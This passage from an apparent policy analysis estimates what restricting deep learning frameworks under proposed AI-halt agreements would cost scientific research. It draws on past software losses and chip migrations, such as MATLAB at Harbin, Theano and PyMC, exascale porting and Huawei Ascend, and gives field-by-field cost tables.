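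It is a weaker answer for CNIS. A machine that has already trained a billion-parameter network would be a natural target for strict checks, and its conventional users would face the same restrictions. The agency could reduce this problem by limiting individual jobs instead of whole machines. For example, it could give full bandwidth to programs it has examined and slow the rest. The draft permits this but doesn't require the agency to choose the least harmful restriction.

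### What each restriction would do to simulation

A full ban on deep learning frameworks would leave GROMACS and LAMMPS working with classical formulas, unless it also covered CUDA. It would stop TORAX, as well as UMA, MACE and DeePMD-kit in their usual forms. Chemists who study reactions would have to return to DFT, which is limited to small systems. NEP might survive, because its developers wrote their own GPU code and trained the network with an evolutionary search, which tries many random changes to the parameters and keeps the helpful ones. But a law that defined a framework as any software for training neural networks would ban that code too.

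A version freeze would do little immediate damage. Researchers could keep training force fields on new DFT data with the last permitted releases, and DeePMD-kit's users could switch frameworks if one stopped supporting their chips. Progress on the largest models would suffer, because MIRI's web draft restricts research on methods like Janus, a new way of dividing training between chips.

Under licensing, a supercomputing centre could hold one licence and check its own users, which would suit national laboratories. International collaborations would be harder to license. DeePMD-kit v3 has authors in China, the United States, Canada, Japan, India, Norway and Switzerland, at universities and at companies including Baidu and ByteDance. If one country refused to license some of them, they could no longer maintain a single shared package. Anyone can now download TORAX and run it on an ordinary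 computer, and a licence requirement would end that for students and small fusion companies.

Limits on training would affect only the largest force fields. Zhou and colleagues list the chips and days that several models took, from which the following upper bounds can be calculated at each chip's top FP16 speed:

- CHGNet (2023) took 8.3 days on one A100, or at most 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. It would need no report.
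- eqV2 (2024) took 6 days on 64 A100s, or at most 1.0 × 10²² FLOP, which is right at the reporting threshold.
- UMA (2025) took 21 days on 256 H200s, or at most 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. It would need a report under the web draft and approval from American and Chinese inspectors under the November 2025 paper.

The 11.5-billion-parameter model that Zhou and colleagues tested would come closer to the ban. They measured its computation but did not train it fully. One pass through their 473 million training examples would take about 4.7 × 10²² FLOP in FP32, or 9.4 × 10²² in FP16-equivalents. The total would exceed 10²⁴ during the eleventh pass, and the project would then need an exemption.

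The simulations involve no training, so no FLOP limit would apply to them, however long they ran. The chip rules could still affect their users. A bandwidth limit could cost a supercomputer most of its speed when it simulates a billion atoms with a classical formula, while a chemist running a neural network on one eight-GPU server might notice no change.

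## What happened when researchers lost software or had to change chips

No government has taken deep learning frameworks away from scientists, so estimates of the cost of doing so have to start from smaller losses. Two Chinese universities lost a commercial mathematics program, and the developers of a statistics package lost the framework it was built on. US national laboratories moved their simulation codes to chips from different makers, and Chinese researchers moved weather and ocean models to Huawei's chips.

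### MATLAB at two universities in Harbin

On 22 May 2020 the US Commerce Department said it would add 24 organisations to its Entity List, including Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed organisation anything that US export rules cover. In the Federal Register (2020), the department accused Harbin Engineering University of acquiring American items for the Chinese military. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2020) reported that the listing took effect on 5 June, and that officials would deny licence applications by default and allow no exceptions.

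The universities lost MATLAB, a program for numerical calculation that engineers use to analyse signals and design control systems. CGTN's *Chinese FM responds to MATLAB's ban on two Chinese universities* reported that MathWorks, MATLAB's American developer, had emailed users to say it could no longer give them technical or customer support. Lew and Xue reported in *US military ban locks two Chinese universities out of popular software* that Harbin Institute of Technology had learned of the ban only that weekend and did not yet know how many students and subjects it affected.

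There is little evidence about the immediate harm. CGTN, a state broadcaster with a reason to play down the ban, reported the views of two anonymous students. One thought researchers would suffer most because they could no longer publish papers that used MATLAB, and the other expected little effect on classes. Users shared lists of free programs with similar functions.

The ban also prompted two mathematicians at Peking University to write a Chinese replacement, Beitai Tianyuan. Peking University's *From “Firecracker” to Breakthrough* (2025) reports that they had a working prototype within half a year and founded a company in 2022, and that more than 300 universities had adopted the software by 2024. The university was promoting its own product, and "adopted" could mean anything from a trial installation to daily use. The account gives no budget. Lu Tiao, one of the two founders, said that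 persuading people to use the software was harder than writing it.

A second Chinese product, MWORKS, is now used in teaching. Of the 104 textbooks on a list that Harbin Institute of Technology put forward for national recognition, one covers systems engineering with MWORKS, two cover programming for Huawei's Ascend chips, and none mentions MATLAB in its title. But the change is slow. *机械工程设计分析中MWORKS替代MATLAB的教学改革探索* (2026), an article about a mechanical engineering course, still describes an urgent need to replace MATLAB. It proposes redesigning the course to make the switch, including its content, teaching methods and assessment.

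Research output is harder to judge. Lu and Xiao (2025), in *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration*, counted papers from seven listed Chinese universities, including both in Harbin. Papers written with American institutions fell after 2019, while papers with Chinese and other foreign partners kept growing until 2023. Lu and Xiao do not claim to have measured a causal effect, and visa refusals, tariffs and the pandemic occurred in the same years. They also date the Harbin listings to May 2019, a year too early. The decline began around the end of 2019, before those listings, so they can't explain its start. None of these data separate the effect of losing MATLAB from the effects of other changes.

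Research on companies placed on the U.S. Entity List doesn't give a usable figure either. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* found that these companies applied for more patents and spent more on research between 2017 and 2022, while another analysis of patent data found fewer and weaker patents.

The ban was also easy for some to get around. In *Another Chinese school dodges US software export controls*, Lew examined tender documents from Beihang University in Beijing, which the United States had sanctioned almost 20 years earlier. Beihang had obtained MATLAB and Adobe's design software through other Chinese companies and advertised a MATLAB course on its website. An American trade lawyer thought it unlikely that Beihang had a licence, though she could not be sure without knowing the details.

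Such purchases were possible because MATLAB remained legal for most of China. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *MATLAB License Renewal Notice* (2026) announced in August that the university had renewed its campus-wide licence. MathWorks imposed a stricter cutoff after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when it stopped sales and support to all customers in Russia and Belarus. A university there could no longer turn to a neighbouring institution with a valid licence.

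The Harbin case most resembles a rule requiring licenses to use frameworks, under which two users would be refused. It gives a realistic estimate of how little warning researchers might get. But it can't show what a weather service would lose without PyTorch, because the software lost was MATLAB, and free programs could already do much of what MATLAB does.

### Theano and the statistics package PyMC

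Theano was an early deep learning framework from Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Its developers announced in 2017 that they would stop working on it and formally stopped in 2018, according to Grabowski and Vieira in *Recent Developments in Pytensor, the Successor Package to Theano*. Most deep learning researchers could move to TensorFlow or PyTorch. The developers of PyMC, a package for Bayesian statistics, had a harder choice because they had built it around Theano.

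Bayesian statistics works out how probable each value of an unknown quantity is, given the data and any earlier knowledge. PyMC does this by drawing thousands of sample values, and it uses derivatives to find the probable ones. Suppose two measurements of a length give 3 and 5, each with a standard error of 1, and nothing else is known about the true length m. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the probability is

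−½ × [(3 − m)² + (5 − m)²]

and its derivative is 8 − 2m. At m = 1 the derivative is 6, so larger values are more probable. At m = 4 it is zero, which marks the most probable value. With one unknown, random guesses would do. With several hundred, almost every random guess lands somewhere improbable, and the derivatives save an enormous amount of computing. *PyMC*, an article by the package's developers, credits Theano's automatic differentiation with making these methods possible in a major rewrite of 2016. PyMC's users therefore depended on a deep learning framework even when their models contained no neural network.

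Theano kept working after its developers left. PyMC's team first tried to rebuild the package on TensorFlow Probability, Google's library for statistical models, but later abandoned this experiment, called PyMC4, according to a notice copied on Ecosyste.ms. In 2020, three years after the announcement, they decided to fork Theano, copying its code and developing it separately. PyMC's *Probabilistic Programming in Python* stated that the package would stay on Theano's successors. The fork was first called Theano-PyMC, then Aesara and, after another fork, PyTensor.

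Grabowski and Vieira explain why Theano suited statisticians. It builds a complete graph of a calculation before running it, and other code can rewrite that graph. A user describes how the data might have arisen, for example as random draws around an unknown average, and the software rewrites this description as a formula for how probable the observed data are. PyTensor's developers kept the rewritable graph but stopped supporting deep learning. PyTensor can also pass its calculations to JAX, so its developers don't have to write all the fast kernels themselves.

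People who only used PyMC had little to do when Theano became Aesara. Bilby, a package for analysing gravitational waves, could call PyMC as one of several ways to fit a model. Pitkin's *Switch PyMC3 to PyMC* described the work on Bilby as mainly replacing the names of the imported packages, after which the tests and both examples ran. A later Bilby note, *Aesara changing to PyTensor within PyMC*, said the change from Aesara to PyTensor should be just as easy. It also suggested dropping PyMC from Bilby, because its author wasn't sure anyone used it.

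Almost all the work therefore fell on a small group of maintainers, and the hours they spent are unknown. The only firm measure of delay is the three years between the end of Theano and a settled plan, during which research with PyMC continued. The case resembles a version freeze because the old release kept working after development stopped. But a strict freeze would have barred the solution PyMC's team eventually chose, PyTensor, which develops Theano's code further.

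### US supercomputing codes on AMD and Intel chips

The US Department of Energy planned its change of chips years ahead. Its Exascale Computing Project began in 2016 to prepare scientific software for computers that perform a billion billion operations per second. Kothe (2022), the project's director, put its budget at $1.8 billion over seven years, with more than 80 teams and about 1,000 researchers.

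Many GPU codes used NVIDIA's CUDA, but the first two of the new machines were Frontier, which has AMD chips and passed the exascale mark in May 2022, and Aurora, which has Intel chips. Moving code from CUDA to AMD's language, HIP, is relatively easy because the two are very similar. Intel's chips could run neither language directly. The Exascale Computing Project (2023) reports that it therefore built a version of HIP for Intel chips, along with the mathematical libraries it needed, so that scientists would not have to rewrite every code again.

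Heroux (2024), who led the project's software work, said that using GPUs well goes "far beyond typical code porting". Programmers first rewrite loops and rearrange data so that thousands of small calculations can run at once. They may then have to change the numerical method, for example to reduce how often processors wait for one another. Sometimes they change the scientific model too. A code written for ordinary processors might look up a gas property in a stored table, but a GPU may be faster recalculating it each time, because its arithmetic has outpaced its memory. Kothe (2023) warned that refactoring a code was so much work that nobody would want to repeat it ten years later.

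The Exascale Computing Project's $1.8 billion budget works out at roughly $22.5 million for each of its 80 teams, but it also covered work by chip and system makers. Kothe (2025) reports that the department gave six of these companies more than $280 million and that they bore 40 to 50 per cent of the cost. If the $280 million came out of the project's budget, about $19 million per team remains. A thousand researchers working full time for seven years would amount to 7,000 person-years, or about 88 per team. That gives $217,000 per person-year, which is a plausible cost for a laboratory scientist with overheads. The project also reports 2,800 funded collaborators, many of whom presumably worked on it for only part of the time.

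These figures overstate the cost of simply changing chips, because the teams also wrote new libraries and added new physics, and many were moving from ordinary processors to GPUs for the first time. The money also paid for a good deal of administration. In his 2025 review, Kothe listed too much reporting and too many meetings among the project's faults, and noted that many teams had found its funding painful at first.

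Performance is equally hard to interpret. According to Heroux, the main target was for at least six of 11 selected applications to improve 50-fold on a figure of merit. This measure compares how fast a code does useful scientific work with its speed at the start of the project. Diachin (2024), the project's last director, reported in *DOE Exascale Computing Project* that it had finished on time and under budget and had far exceeded expectations. But the new machines were much larger and faster than the old ones, so we can't tell from a 50-fold gain what share of an AMD chip's top speed a converted CUDA code reaches, or how much speed it lost in the move.

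The laboratories also kept their NVIDIA machines, and the project's libraries had to run on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, so a team could check a new version against one that already worked. Among the codes described earlier, ICON and LAMMPS are the closest parallels because they contain large amounts of hand-written scientific code. A PyTorch model such as AIFS is easier to move to different chips, because PyTorch's maintainers and AMD have already written most of the kernels it needs.

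### Weather and ocean models on Huawei chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Huawei sells its own chips, called Ascend, with a kernel library called CANN and a deep learning framework called MindSpore. A Chinese research group that switches to Ascend can keep using PyTorch or switch to MindSpore as well.

In *Deploying Atmospheric and Oceanic AI Models on Chinese Hardware and Framework*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2025) moved AI-GOMS, a neural network that makes 30-day ocean forecasts, to a Chinese framework and Chinese chips. They also timed two weather models, FourCastNet and GraphCast, under PyTorch. The tests used NVIDIA's A100, Huawei's Ascend 910B and the DCU, made by the Chinese company Sugon. Training ran on 16 chips, and the hours in the table are for a batch size of one.

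| Task | A100, PyTorch | Ascend 910B, PyTorch | Ascend 910B, MindSpore | DCU, PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training AI-GOMS | 147 hours | 149 hours | 134 hours | 210 hours |
| One AI-GOMS forecast step | 0.675 s | 0.680 s | 0.605 s | 0.705 s |
| One FourCastNet forecast step | 0.353 s | 0.389 s | Not ported | 0.400 s |
| One GraphCast forecast step | 1.035 s | 1.169 s | Not ported | Not reported |

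Under PyTorch, the Huawei chip took 2 per cent longer than the A100 to train AI-GOMS, or 3 per cent longer at a batch size of two. The DCU took 43 per cent longer according to the paper's table, although the text gives 29 per cent. Forecasts on the Huawei chip were 1 per cent slower for AI-GOMS, 10 per cent slower for FourCastNet and 13 per cent slower for GraphCast, whose calculations are less regular.

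MindSpore seems to have cut training time on the Huawei chip by 10 per cent, but most of that saving came from stopping earlier. Each pass through the data was only about 2 per cent faster. The researchers stopped each run when the loss levelled off, which happened after 55 passes with MindSpore instead of 60. A different random starting point might also have changed the number of passes.

The A100 results may also be a weak baseline. Sun and colleagues cite a training time of about 34 hours on 16 A100s for AI-GOMS, yet their own A100 runs took 113 to 147 hours. If a better-tuned A100 run would have been much faster, the true slowdown on Ascend could be larger. Sun and colleagues come from Tsinghua University and Huawei, so they also had an interest in a good result.

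Rewriting AI-GOMS for MindSpore took considerable work. Unlike PyTorch, MindSpore in its fast mode needs the whole computational graph in advance, so the team redesigned the model's logic and declared the size of every input. MindSpore also lacked some operations, including the Fourier transforms that AI-GOMS depends on. The researchers used equivalents where they existed, wrote some operations themselves and rebuilt others from simpler ones. They don't report how many people this took or how long. PyTorch's Fourier transforms have no active maintainer, so physical scientists may be unusually exposed to such gaps.

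The ported model was nearly as accurate as the original, with deviations under 5 per cent. Currents and salinity matched well, but surface temperature was somewhat less accurate. Sun and colleagues suspect differences in rounding or how the two frameworks approximate certain operations, but they did not isolate the cause. A forecasting centre would have to identify the cause before relying on the new version.

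Other accounts of moving to Huawei's Ascend chips disagree about how much work it takes. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), which promotes a Huawei system, describes porting as nearly effortless, with PyTorch users adding an adapter called torch_npu and running their existing code with few changes. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion after moving two real workloads, one of them a test system for models that interpret medical images and text. The researchers encountered many failures caused by Huawei's chip, compiler and libraries rather than by the models, and the documentation covered few of them. The second paper is better evidence of the labour involved, because the researchers had to make an existing system work. However, they ran very large models, which strain a new chip more than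 a typical scientific network does.

Researchers have begun to automate the tuning that follows a port to a new chip. *TrainBridge* (2026) uses AI agents to speed up training programs on the newer Ascend 910C, guided by how the same programs compile for GPUs. Its tests compare the chip with NVIDIA's H100 on small language and image models, and count a speedup only if loss or accuracy stays nearly the same. If such tools work on scientific code, porting could take much less labour than today's estimates assume.

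### What a worldwide ban would take away

In all four cases, the people affected could switch to something that was still legal, but a worldwide full ban would remove many of those options. The Chinese team, for example, switched to MindSpore, another deep learning framework. A ban on PyTorch would cover MindSpore too, so the team would have had no legal framework to switch to.

PyTensor would be a borderline case. It computes derivatives and grew out of a deep learning framework, but its developers no longer support deep learning. It might stay legal if the law defined frameworks by their purpose, but not if the law covered any general tool for automatic differentiation. MATLAB's free substitutes would mostly be unaffected, since people use them mainly for ordinary calculation. The effect on GPU code would depend on whether the ban covered CUDA and HIP.

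Each group also relied on people elsewhere whose work continued as before. MWORKS does its numerical work in Julia, an open-source language that an international community maintains. Sun and colleagues compared their port with a working PyTorch version on A100s, just as OpenFold's developers checked their rebuild against AlphaFold 2. A worldwide ban would stop outside maintenance and could make it illegal to run such reference versions. Researchers would also have no neighbouring university to buy a licence from. Some would still use old copies secretly, as Beihang's purchases suggest, but a weather service or a device manufacturer could not build a public service on illegal software.

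The other three forms of restriction are closer to these cases. Licensed use could resemble the Harbin case, and a version freeze that allowed maintenance could resemble Theano. Limits on chips could resemble the move to Ascend if buyers could still get some other chip. Even then, researchers would have fewer and fewer substitutes, because MIRI's restrictions on designing more efficient chips would apply to Huawei and AMD as well as NVIDIA.

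### Numbers that can enter an estimate

| Number | Use in an estimate | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks from announcement to loss | Shortest realistic notice | A treaty would probably allow longer |
| Half a year to a prototype, about four years to wide use | Time to write replacement software from scratch | Too short for a framework, which also needs fast kernels for several chips |
| Three years to settle on a successor | Delay for a small project whose framework ends | Too long if money is available, since PyMC's team also spent time on a failed experiment |
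| Up to 88 person-years and $19–22.5 million per team | Upper limit for moving a large conventional code | Too high, because teams also did new science |
| Training 2–3 per cent slower, forecasts 1–13 per cent slower | Running cost after a successful port to a comparable chip | Too low if the A100 baseline was poorly tuned |
| Training 43 per cent slower | Running cost on a weaker chip | Specific to one chip and one ocean model |

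The person-years and dollars come from dividing the exascale project's totals evenly, so they describe an average team, not any particular code. A small code with a few users could cost far less. None of these figures gives the labour needed to move one scientific neural network between frameworks. OpenFold is a better guide to that, although the work also included retraining the model and rewriting its slowest parts.

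An estimate should exclude the 50-fold gain on the exascale machines, because most of it could have come from new hardware. It should also exclude the fall in American co-authorship at the listed universities and the conflicting patent studies, because these reflect the effect of sanctions as a whole. Beitai Tianyuan's count of 300 universities shows that a substitute can spread, but not how much work those universities now do with it.

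## What each form of restriction would cost permitted research

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much a restriction on frameworks would harm science. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up beneficial AI capabilities and imposes costs on industry and financial markets, but they quantify neither. A rough estimate is still possible from a few measured numbers and a larger number of assumptions. Anyone who disagrees with an assumption can change it and redo the arithmetic.

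### The formula and an invented case

The cost has three parts:

cost = rewriting and retesting + (yearly research spending × share using frameworks × share of output lost × years to a substitute) + (yearly upkeep × years in force)

Rewriting and retesting is the one-off work of moving programs to other software and checking the results. Lost research is the work scientists can't do while they wait for a substitute. Upkeep is the yearly cost of maintaining the software once the companies that now pay for it stop.

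Suppose a country spends $10 billion a year on a field, and a fifth of the work uses frameworks. A restriction cuts that work's output by 40 per cent for three years, until a substitute arrives. The lost research is worth $10 billion × 0.2 × 0.4 × 3 = $2.4 billion. If scientists also rewrite 50 programs at $2 million each, and the government spends $40 million a year on upkeep for ten years, the rewriting adds $0.1 billion and the upkeep $0.4 billion, for a total of $2.9 billion.

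The formula holds the loss constant until the substitute arrives. If output recovered evenly over the three years, the loss would be half as large, $1.2 billion. The formula also values research at what it cost to do, although a better storm warning or a new drug can be worth far more.

### How much research uses AI

Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) provide the best available measure of AI use across all science in *When AI Meets Science*. They took about 228 million works from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly publications, and used a language model to pick out the sentences on methods in each abstract and label each method as AI or not. Human coders checked 911 abstracts. Among 2024 works that reported any method, AI methods appeared in 10.7 per cent in the physical sciences and engineering, 4.4 per cent in the life sciences and 3.8 per cent in the health sciences.

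These shares could overstate how much research depends on deep learning frameworks, because "AI" includes methods that don't need them. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists the AI methods that natural scientists use most. They include neural networks, but also support vector machines and principal component analysis, two older techniques that run on ordinary statistical software. The physical sciences figure also includes computer science, where the share was 23.5 per cent. Chemistry and materials science had the lowest shares in that group.

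The shares could also be too low, because many abstracts don't mention the methods. Castro-Torres and colleagues checked this on about 348,000 articles from PLOS ONE. For 2020 to 2024, they found AI methods in 12.4 per cent of the full texts but only 4.6 per cent of the abstracts. They doubt that AI use in science as a whole is as high as the full texts suggest, since PLOS ONE publishes mostly quantitative work.

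Other counts measure different things. Hao and colleagues found AI in 0.75 per cent of 41.3 million natural science papers, but they pooled all years since 1980. *Oil & Water?* (2024) classed nearly 9 per cent of papers from 2022 as engaged with AI, but it counted papers that contain AI terms, including those that only discuss the technology. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) looked only at foundation models, the large pre-trained models that people adapt to many tasks. It found that 1.1 per cent of publications in 2024 used one unchanged and 0.3 per cent customised one.

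Synovic and colleagues found deep learning in 4,656 of 6,956 natural science papers, or 67 per cent. This figure is the most likely to mislead, because they chose the papers by searching for deep learning terms. It overstates the share of natural science that uses deep learning, and using it in the formula would inflate the result about twelvefold.

In the estimates below, the middle case uses the 2024 shares from abstracts. The low case halves those shares, assuming that half of the AI methods need no framework, and the high case multiplies them by 2.7.

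### How much money is involved

*Higher education R&D expenditures*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a US government agency, reports American universities' research spending by field for the 2024 financial year. Its categories don't match the five fields exactly. Weather and climate both fall under atmospheric science and meteorology ($737 million), so the table below splits that amount evenly between them and adds ocean sciences to climate. Protein research and medical imaging have no categories of their own, so their rows cover all of biology and all of health research, including other uses of AI in those subjects.

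| Field | Spending lines | Yearly spending | Share using AI | Framework-based research per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Half of atmospheric science | $0.37 billion | 10.7% | $39 million |
| Climate | Half of atmospheric science, ocean sciences | $1.87 billion | 10.7% | $200 million |
| Proteins, with other biology | Biological and biomedical sciences | $20.8 billion | 4.4% | $914 million |
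| Medical imaging, with other health research | Health sciences | $38.5 billion | 3.8% | $1,463 million |
| Physics simulation | Physics, chemistry, materials | $7.1 billion | 10.7% | $761 million |

American universities spend about $69 billion a year on these subjects, including about $3.4 billion on research that uses AI. The $3.4 billion estimate assumes that a project with AI costs as much as one without. Both figures exclude companies, government laboratories, national weather services and every other country, so a world total would be several times larger.

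### How much output researchers would lose

Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't. If AI caused the whole difference, losing it would cut their output by 67 per cent (1 − 1/3.02). But productive, well-funded scientists may also adopt AI sooner. The gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but that comparison removes only part of this bias, so 67 per cent is an upper limit.

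A lower estimate comes from the same study's finding that teams that write AI papers are 19 per cent smaller on average. If that difference were entirely due to labour saved by AI, the same staff would write about 19 per cent fewer papers without AI.

A middle figure comes from the United States, where in August 2001 the Bush administration put conditions on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, compared papers citing the field's founding work with papers citing RNA interference, an unaffected breakthrough of the same period. American output fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. Most of the gap arose from 2001 to 2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007.

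Scientists recovered by finding other money and working with colleagues abroad, and those at elite universities recovered almost completely. Under a worldwide ban on frameworks, working with colleagues abroad would not help, but scientists would still have their ordinary funding. The estimates for a full ban use losses of 20, 40 and 67 per cent for the low, middle and high cases.

Weather and climate researchers would lose less, because physics-based models can do much of what deep learning models do. The estimates for a full ban, a version freeze and licensed use therefore halve the percentage for these two fields.

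### The five fields compared

No source states how long each field would take to recover from a full ban, so the last column of this table contains assumptions for the middle case.

| Field | Main frameworks | Computation to train a typical system | Fallback | Years to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | PyTorch, JAX | At most 5 × 10²¹ FLOP (AIFS) | Physics-based forecasts | 3 |
| Climate | JAX, PyTorch | At most 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP (ACE2.5) | Conventional climate models | 3 |
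| Proteins | JAX, PyTorch | At most 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP (AlphaFold 2, one run) | Published database, laboratory work | 5 |
| Medical imaging | PyTorch | At most 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP (nnU-Net, 15 runs) | Radiologists, outlines by hand | 4 |
| Physics simulation | PyTorch, JAX, TensorFlow | From 2 × 10²⁰ (CHGNet) to 5 × 10²³ FLOP (UMA) | Classical formulas, quantum calculations | 4 |

To recover from a full ban, researchers would have to write single-purpose programs with derivatives worked out by hand, and the law would have to allow this. Weather centres already have engineers who do such work. Protein models are harder to rewrite because their triangle updates need fast custom kernels. A U-Net is simple to rewrite, but regulators would then have to examine many changed devices. The low case halves the recovery times. The high case sets them all at ten years, the assumed length of the restriction, though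 MIRI thinks a halt might have to last decades.

### Assumptions for each form of restriction

| Form | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 20% of output lost for half the recovery time | 40% lost for the recovery time | 67% lost for ten years |
| Version freeze | 1% lost for ten years | 5% lost for ten years | 20% lost for ten years |
| Licensed use | 5% lost for one year | 10% lost for three years | 34% lost for ten years |
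| Training and chip limits | A tenth of the work loses 1% for ten years | A tenth loses 10% for ten years | A tenth loses 40% for ten years |

Only the estimate for the full ban includes the cost of rewriting software. The middle case assumes ten person-years per program, at $217,000 per person-year, the average that US laboratories spent in their exascale project. It assumes 20 programs each for weather and climate, and 50 each for biology and physics simulation. It also assumes one person-year for each of about 800 medical devices, half of those the FDA lists. The low case assumes a fifth as much work. The high case uses the exascale project's 88 person-years per program, and a tenth of that per device.

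The harm from a version freeze would build up slowly. The middle case assumes no loss for five years, then a steady rise to 20 per cent in the tenth year as old chips wear out, which averages 5 per cent over the decade. The high case assumes a steady rise from zero to 40 per cent over the ten years. The low case assumes that maintainers are still allowed to fix bugs and support new chips. A low figure is more plausible if the freeze comes with MIRI's limits on chip design, because manufacturers would keep making chips that the last permitted release already supports.

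For licensed use, the low case assumes that each researcher spends about two and a half weeks on a one-time registration. The middle case assumes that a quarter of the research happens at places that wait three years for a licence and lose 40 per cent of their output meanwhile. The high case is based on the American rules on dangerous pathogens, the closest parallel to a licensing system for research tools.

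After 2001, laboratories that held pathogens such as anthrax had to register with the government, and their staff had to pass a security check. According to Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, the number of papers per million dollars of funding fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax, from 14 to 6 for Ebola, and from 26 to 17 for a comparable pathogen outside the rules. If Ebola research had declined at the same rate as research on the comparison pathogen, it would have produced about 9 papers per million dollars, so the actual figure was 34 per cent lower than expected. The same calculation gives a gap of 73 per cent for anthrax. The rules may not explain all of this, because money for biodefence rose sharply after the anthrax letters of 2001, and new laboratories need time before they publish. The high case therefore uses the smaller gap, but applies it for the full ten years because inspections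 and paperwork recur every year.

Training and chip limits would affect only people who use large machines. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* cites an estimate that 8 to 11 per cent of computational science papers rely on supercomputers, so these cases assume that a tenth of framework-based research would face delays. In weather, climate and physics, the limits could also slow conventional simulations, which use no framework, so the high case for these fields applies the loss to a tenth of all research spending. Weather and climate get no reduction for being able to fall back on physics-based models, because the limits would slow those too.

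Upkeep adds no cost in the low case, because companies continue to pay for it. In the middle case it costs $40 million a year, which covers 100 engineers and PyTorch's current testing bill of $18 million. In the high case it costs $127 million a year, with 500 engineers. Under a full ban, this money would maintain the programs that replace the frameworks. A version freeze adds no upkeep cost, because a strict freeze forbids upkeep and companies would pay for it under a lenient one.

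### The estimates

Each cell gives the low, middle and high cost over ten years, in millions of dollars, for research at American universities.

| Field | Full ban | Version freeze | Licensed use | Training and chip limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 12 / 67 / 740 | 1 / 10 / 110 | under 1 / 6 / 180 | under 1 / 4 / 150 |
| Climate | 24 / 160 / 2,200 | 5 / 50 / 540 | 2 / 30 / 920 | 1 / 20 / 750 |
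| Proteins, with other biology | 250 / 1,900 / 17,000 | 46 / 460 / 4,900 | 23 / 270 / 8,400 | 5 / 91 / 990 |
| Medical imaging, with other health research | 330 / 2,500 / 28,000 | 73 / 730 / 7,900 | 37 / 440 / 13,000 | 7 / 150 / 1,600 |
| Physics simulation | 170 / 1,300 / 15,000 | 38 / 380 / 4,100 | 19 / 230 / 7,000 | 4 / 76 / 2,800 |
| Upkeep, all fields | 0 / 400 / 1,300 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 400 / 1,300 | 0 / 400 / 1,300 |
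| Total | 790 / 6,400 / 64,000 | 160 / 1,600 / 18,000 | 81 / 1,400 / 31,000 | 17 / 730 / 7,600 |

For example, the middle estimate of lost protein research under a full ban is $914 million × 0.4 × 5 = $1,828 million. Rewriting 50 programs at $2.17 million each adds $109 million, for a total of about $1.9 billion.

In the middle case, a full ban would cost $6.4 billion, or about 9 per cent of what American universities spend on these subjects in one year. Biology and health account for about 70 per cent of the cost because their budgets are large, even though their researchers use AI less often than physicists do.

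The ranges are wide because the low and high cases push every input in the same direction, which is unlikely. The ranking of the four forms is more reliable than the amounts. A full ban costs the most in all three cases, and training and chip limits cost the least. Licensed use and a version freeze cost about the same in the middle case, but licensing has a much wider range. If licensing turned out like the pathogen rules, it could cost more than a strict freeze.

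The weather row probably understates the effects of restriction more than any other row, because national weather services do most of the forecasting and their budgets are not in these figures. Under a full ban, the public would also lose the 12 to 24 hours of warning that AIFS adds to many medium-range forecasts.

### The input that matters most

This table shows how the middle estimate for a full ban, $6.4 billion, changes when one input at a time is set to its low or high value.

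| Input | Total with the low value | Total with the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research using frameworks | $3.6 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Years to a substitute | $3.6 billion | $13.9 billion |
| Share of output lost | $3.6 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Rewriting and retesting | $6.0 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Upkeep | $6.0 billion | $7.3 billion |

The total depends most on the share of research that uses frameworks. If that share were 67 per cent, the figure from Synovic and colleagues, the total would be about $79 billion. Checking which software was used in a random sample of papers would narrow the range more than any other single piece of evidence.

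The choice of restriction affects the total more than any of these inputs does. Moving from a full ban to training and chip limits divides the middle total by almost nine, while switching from the high value for framework use to the low one divides it by about four.

A law that makes some AI research a crime could also deter researchers from permitted work. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects such a law to cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. If one in twenty researchers who lawfully use frameworks stopped doing so, and each lost 40 per cent of their output over ten years, the cost would be about $0.7 billion, as much as the middle estimate for training and chip limits.

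### Licences and the users they would spare

Supporters of a prohibition could answer that licences would let most scientists carry on, and that the high estimate describes a badly designed system. The pathogen rules do suggest that scale is a problem. Morse reports that at the end of 2012 they covered somewhat more than 400 facilities and 13,171 people. PyTorch must have far more users, so a regulator that checked each person would need a much larger staff than the pathogen programme. Issuing one licence per university, and making the university answer for its own staff, would be far cheaper.

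A regulator could also exempt everyone who only runs finished models. The two available counts give different estimates of how many people that would spare. In the sample from Synovic and colleagues, 2,823 of the 4,656 deep learning papers reused no pre-trained model, so that work presumably involved training a new one. Another 1,329 adapted an existing model, which usually requires training software. (The paper gives this as 70 per cent of the 1,833 papers that reused a model, but its counts give 72.5 per cent.) Together, 89 per cent of the deep learning papers probably needed to train something, so by this count the exemption would spare about a tenth of users.

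According to *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, however, only about a fifth of the papers that use foundation models customise them, so the exemption would spare about four-fifths. The figures differ partly because many scientists now query a general language model without changing it, whereas the papers in the keyword search more often built a network for one task. AIFS, AlphaFold and nnU-Net all belong to the second type. An exemption for finished models would therefore help many casual users but few of the groups that develop weather, protein or imaging systems.

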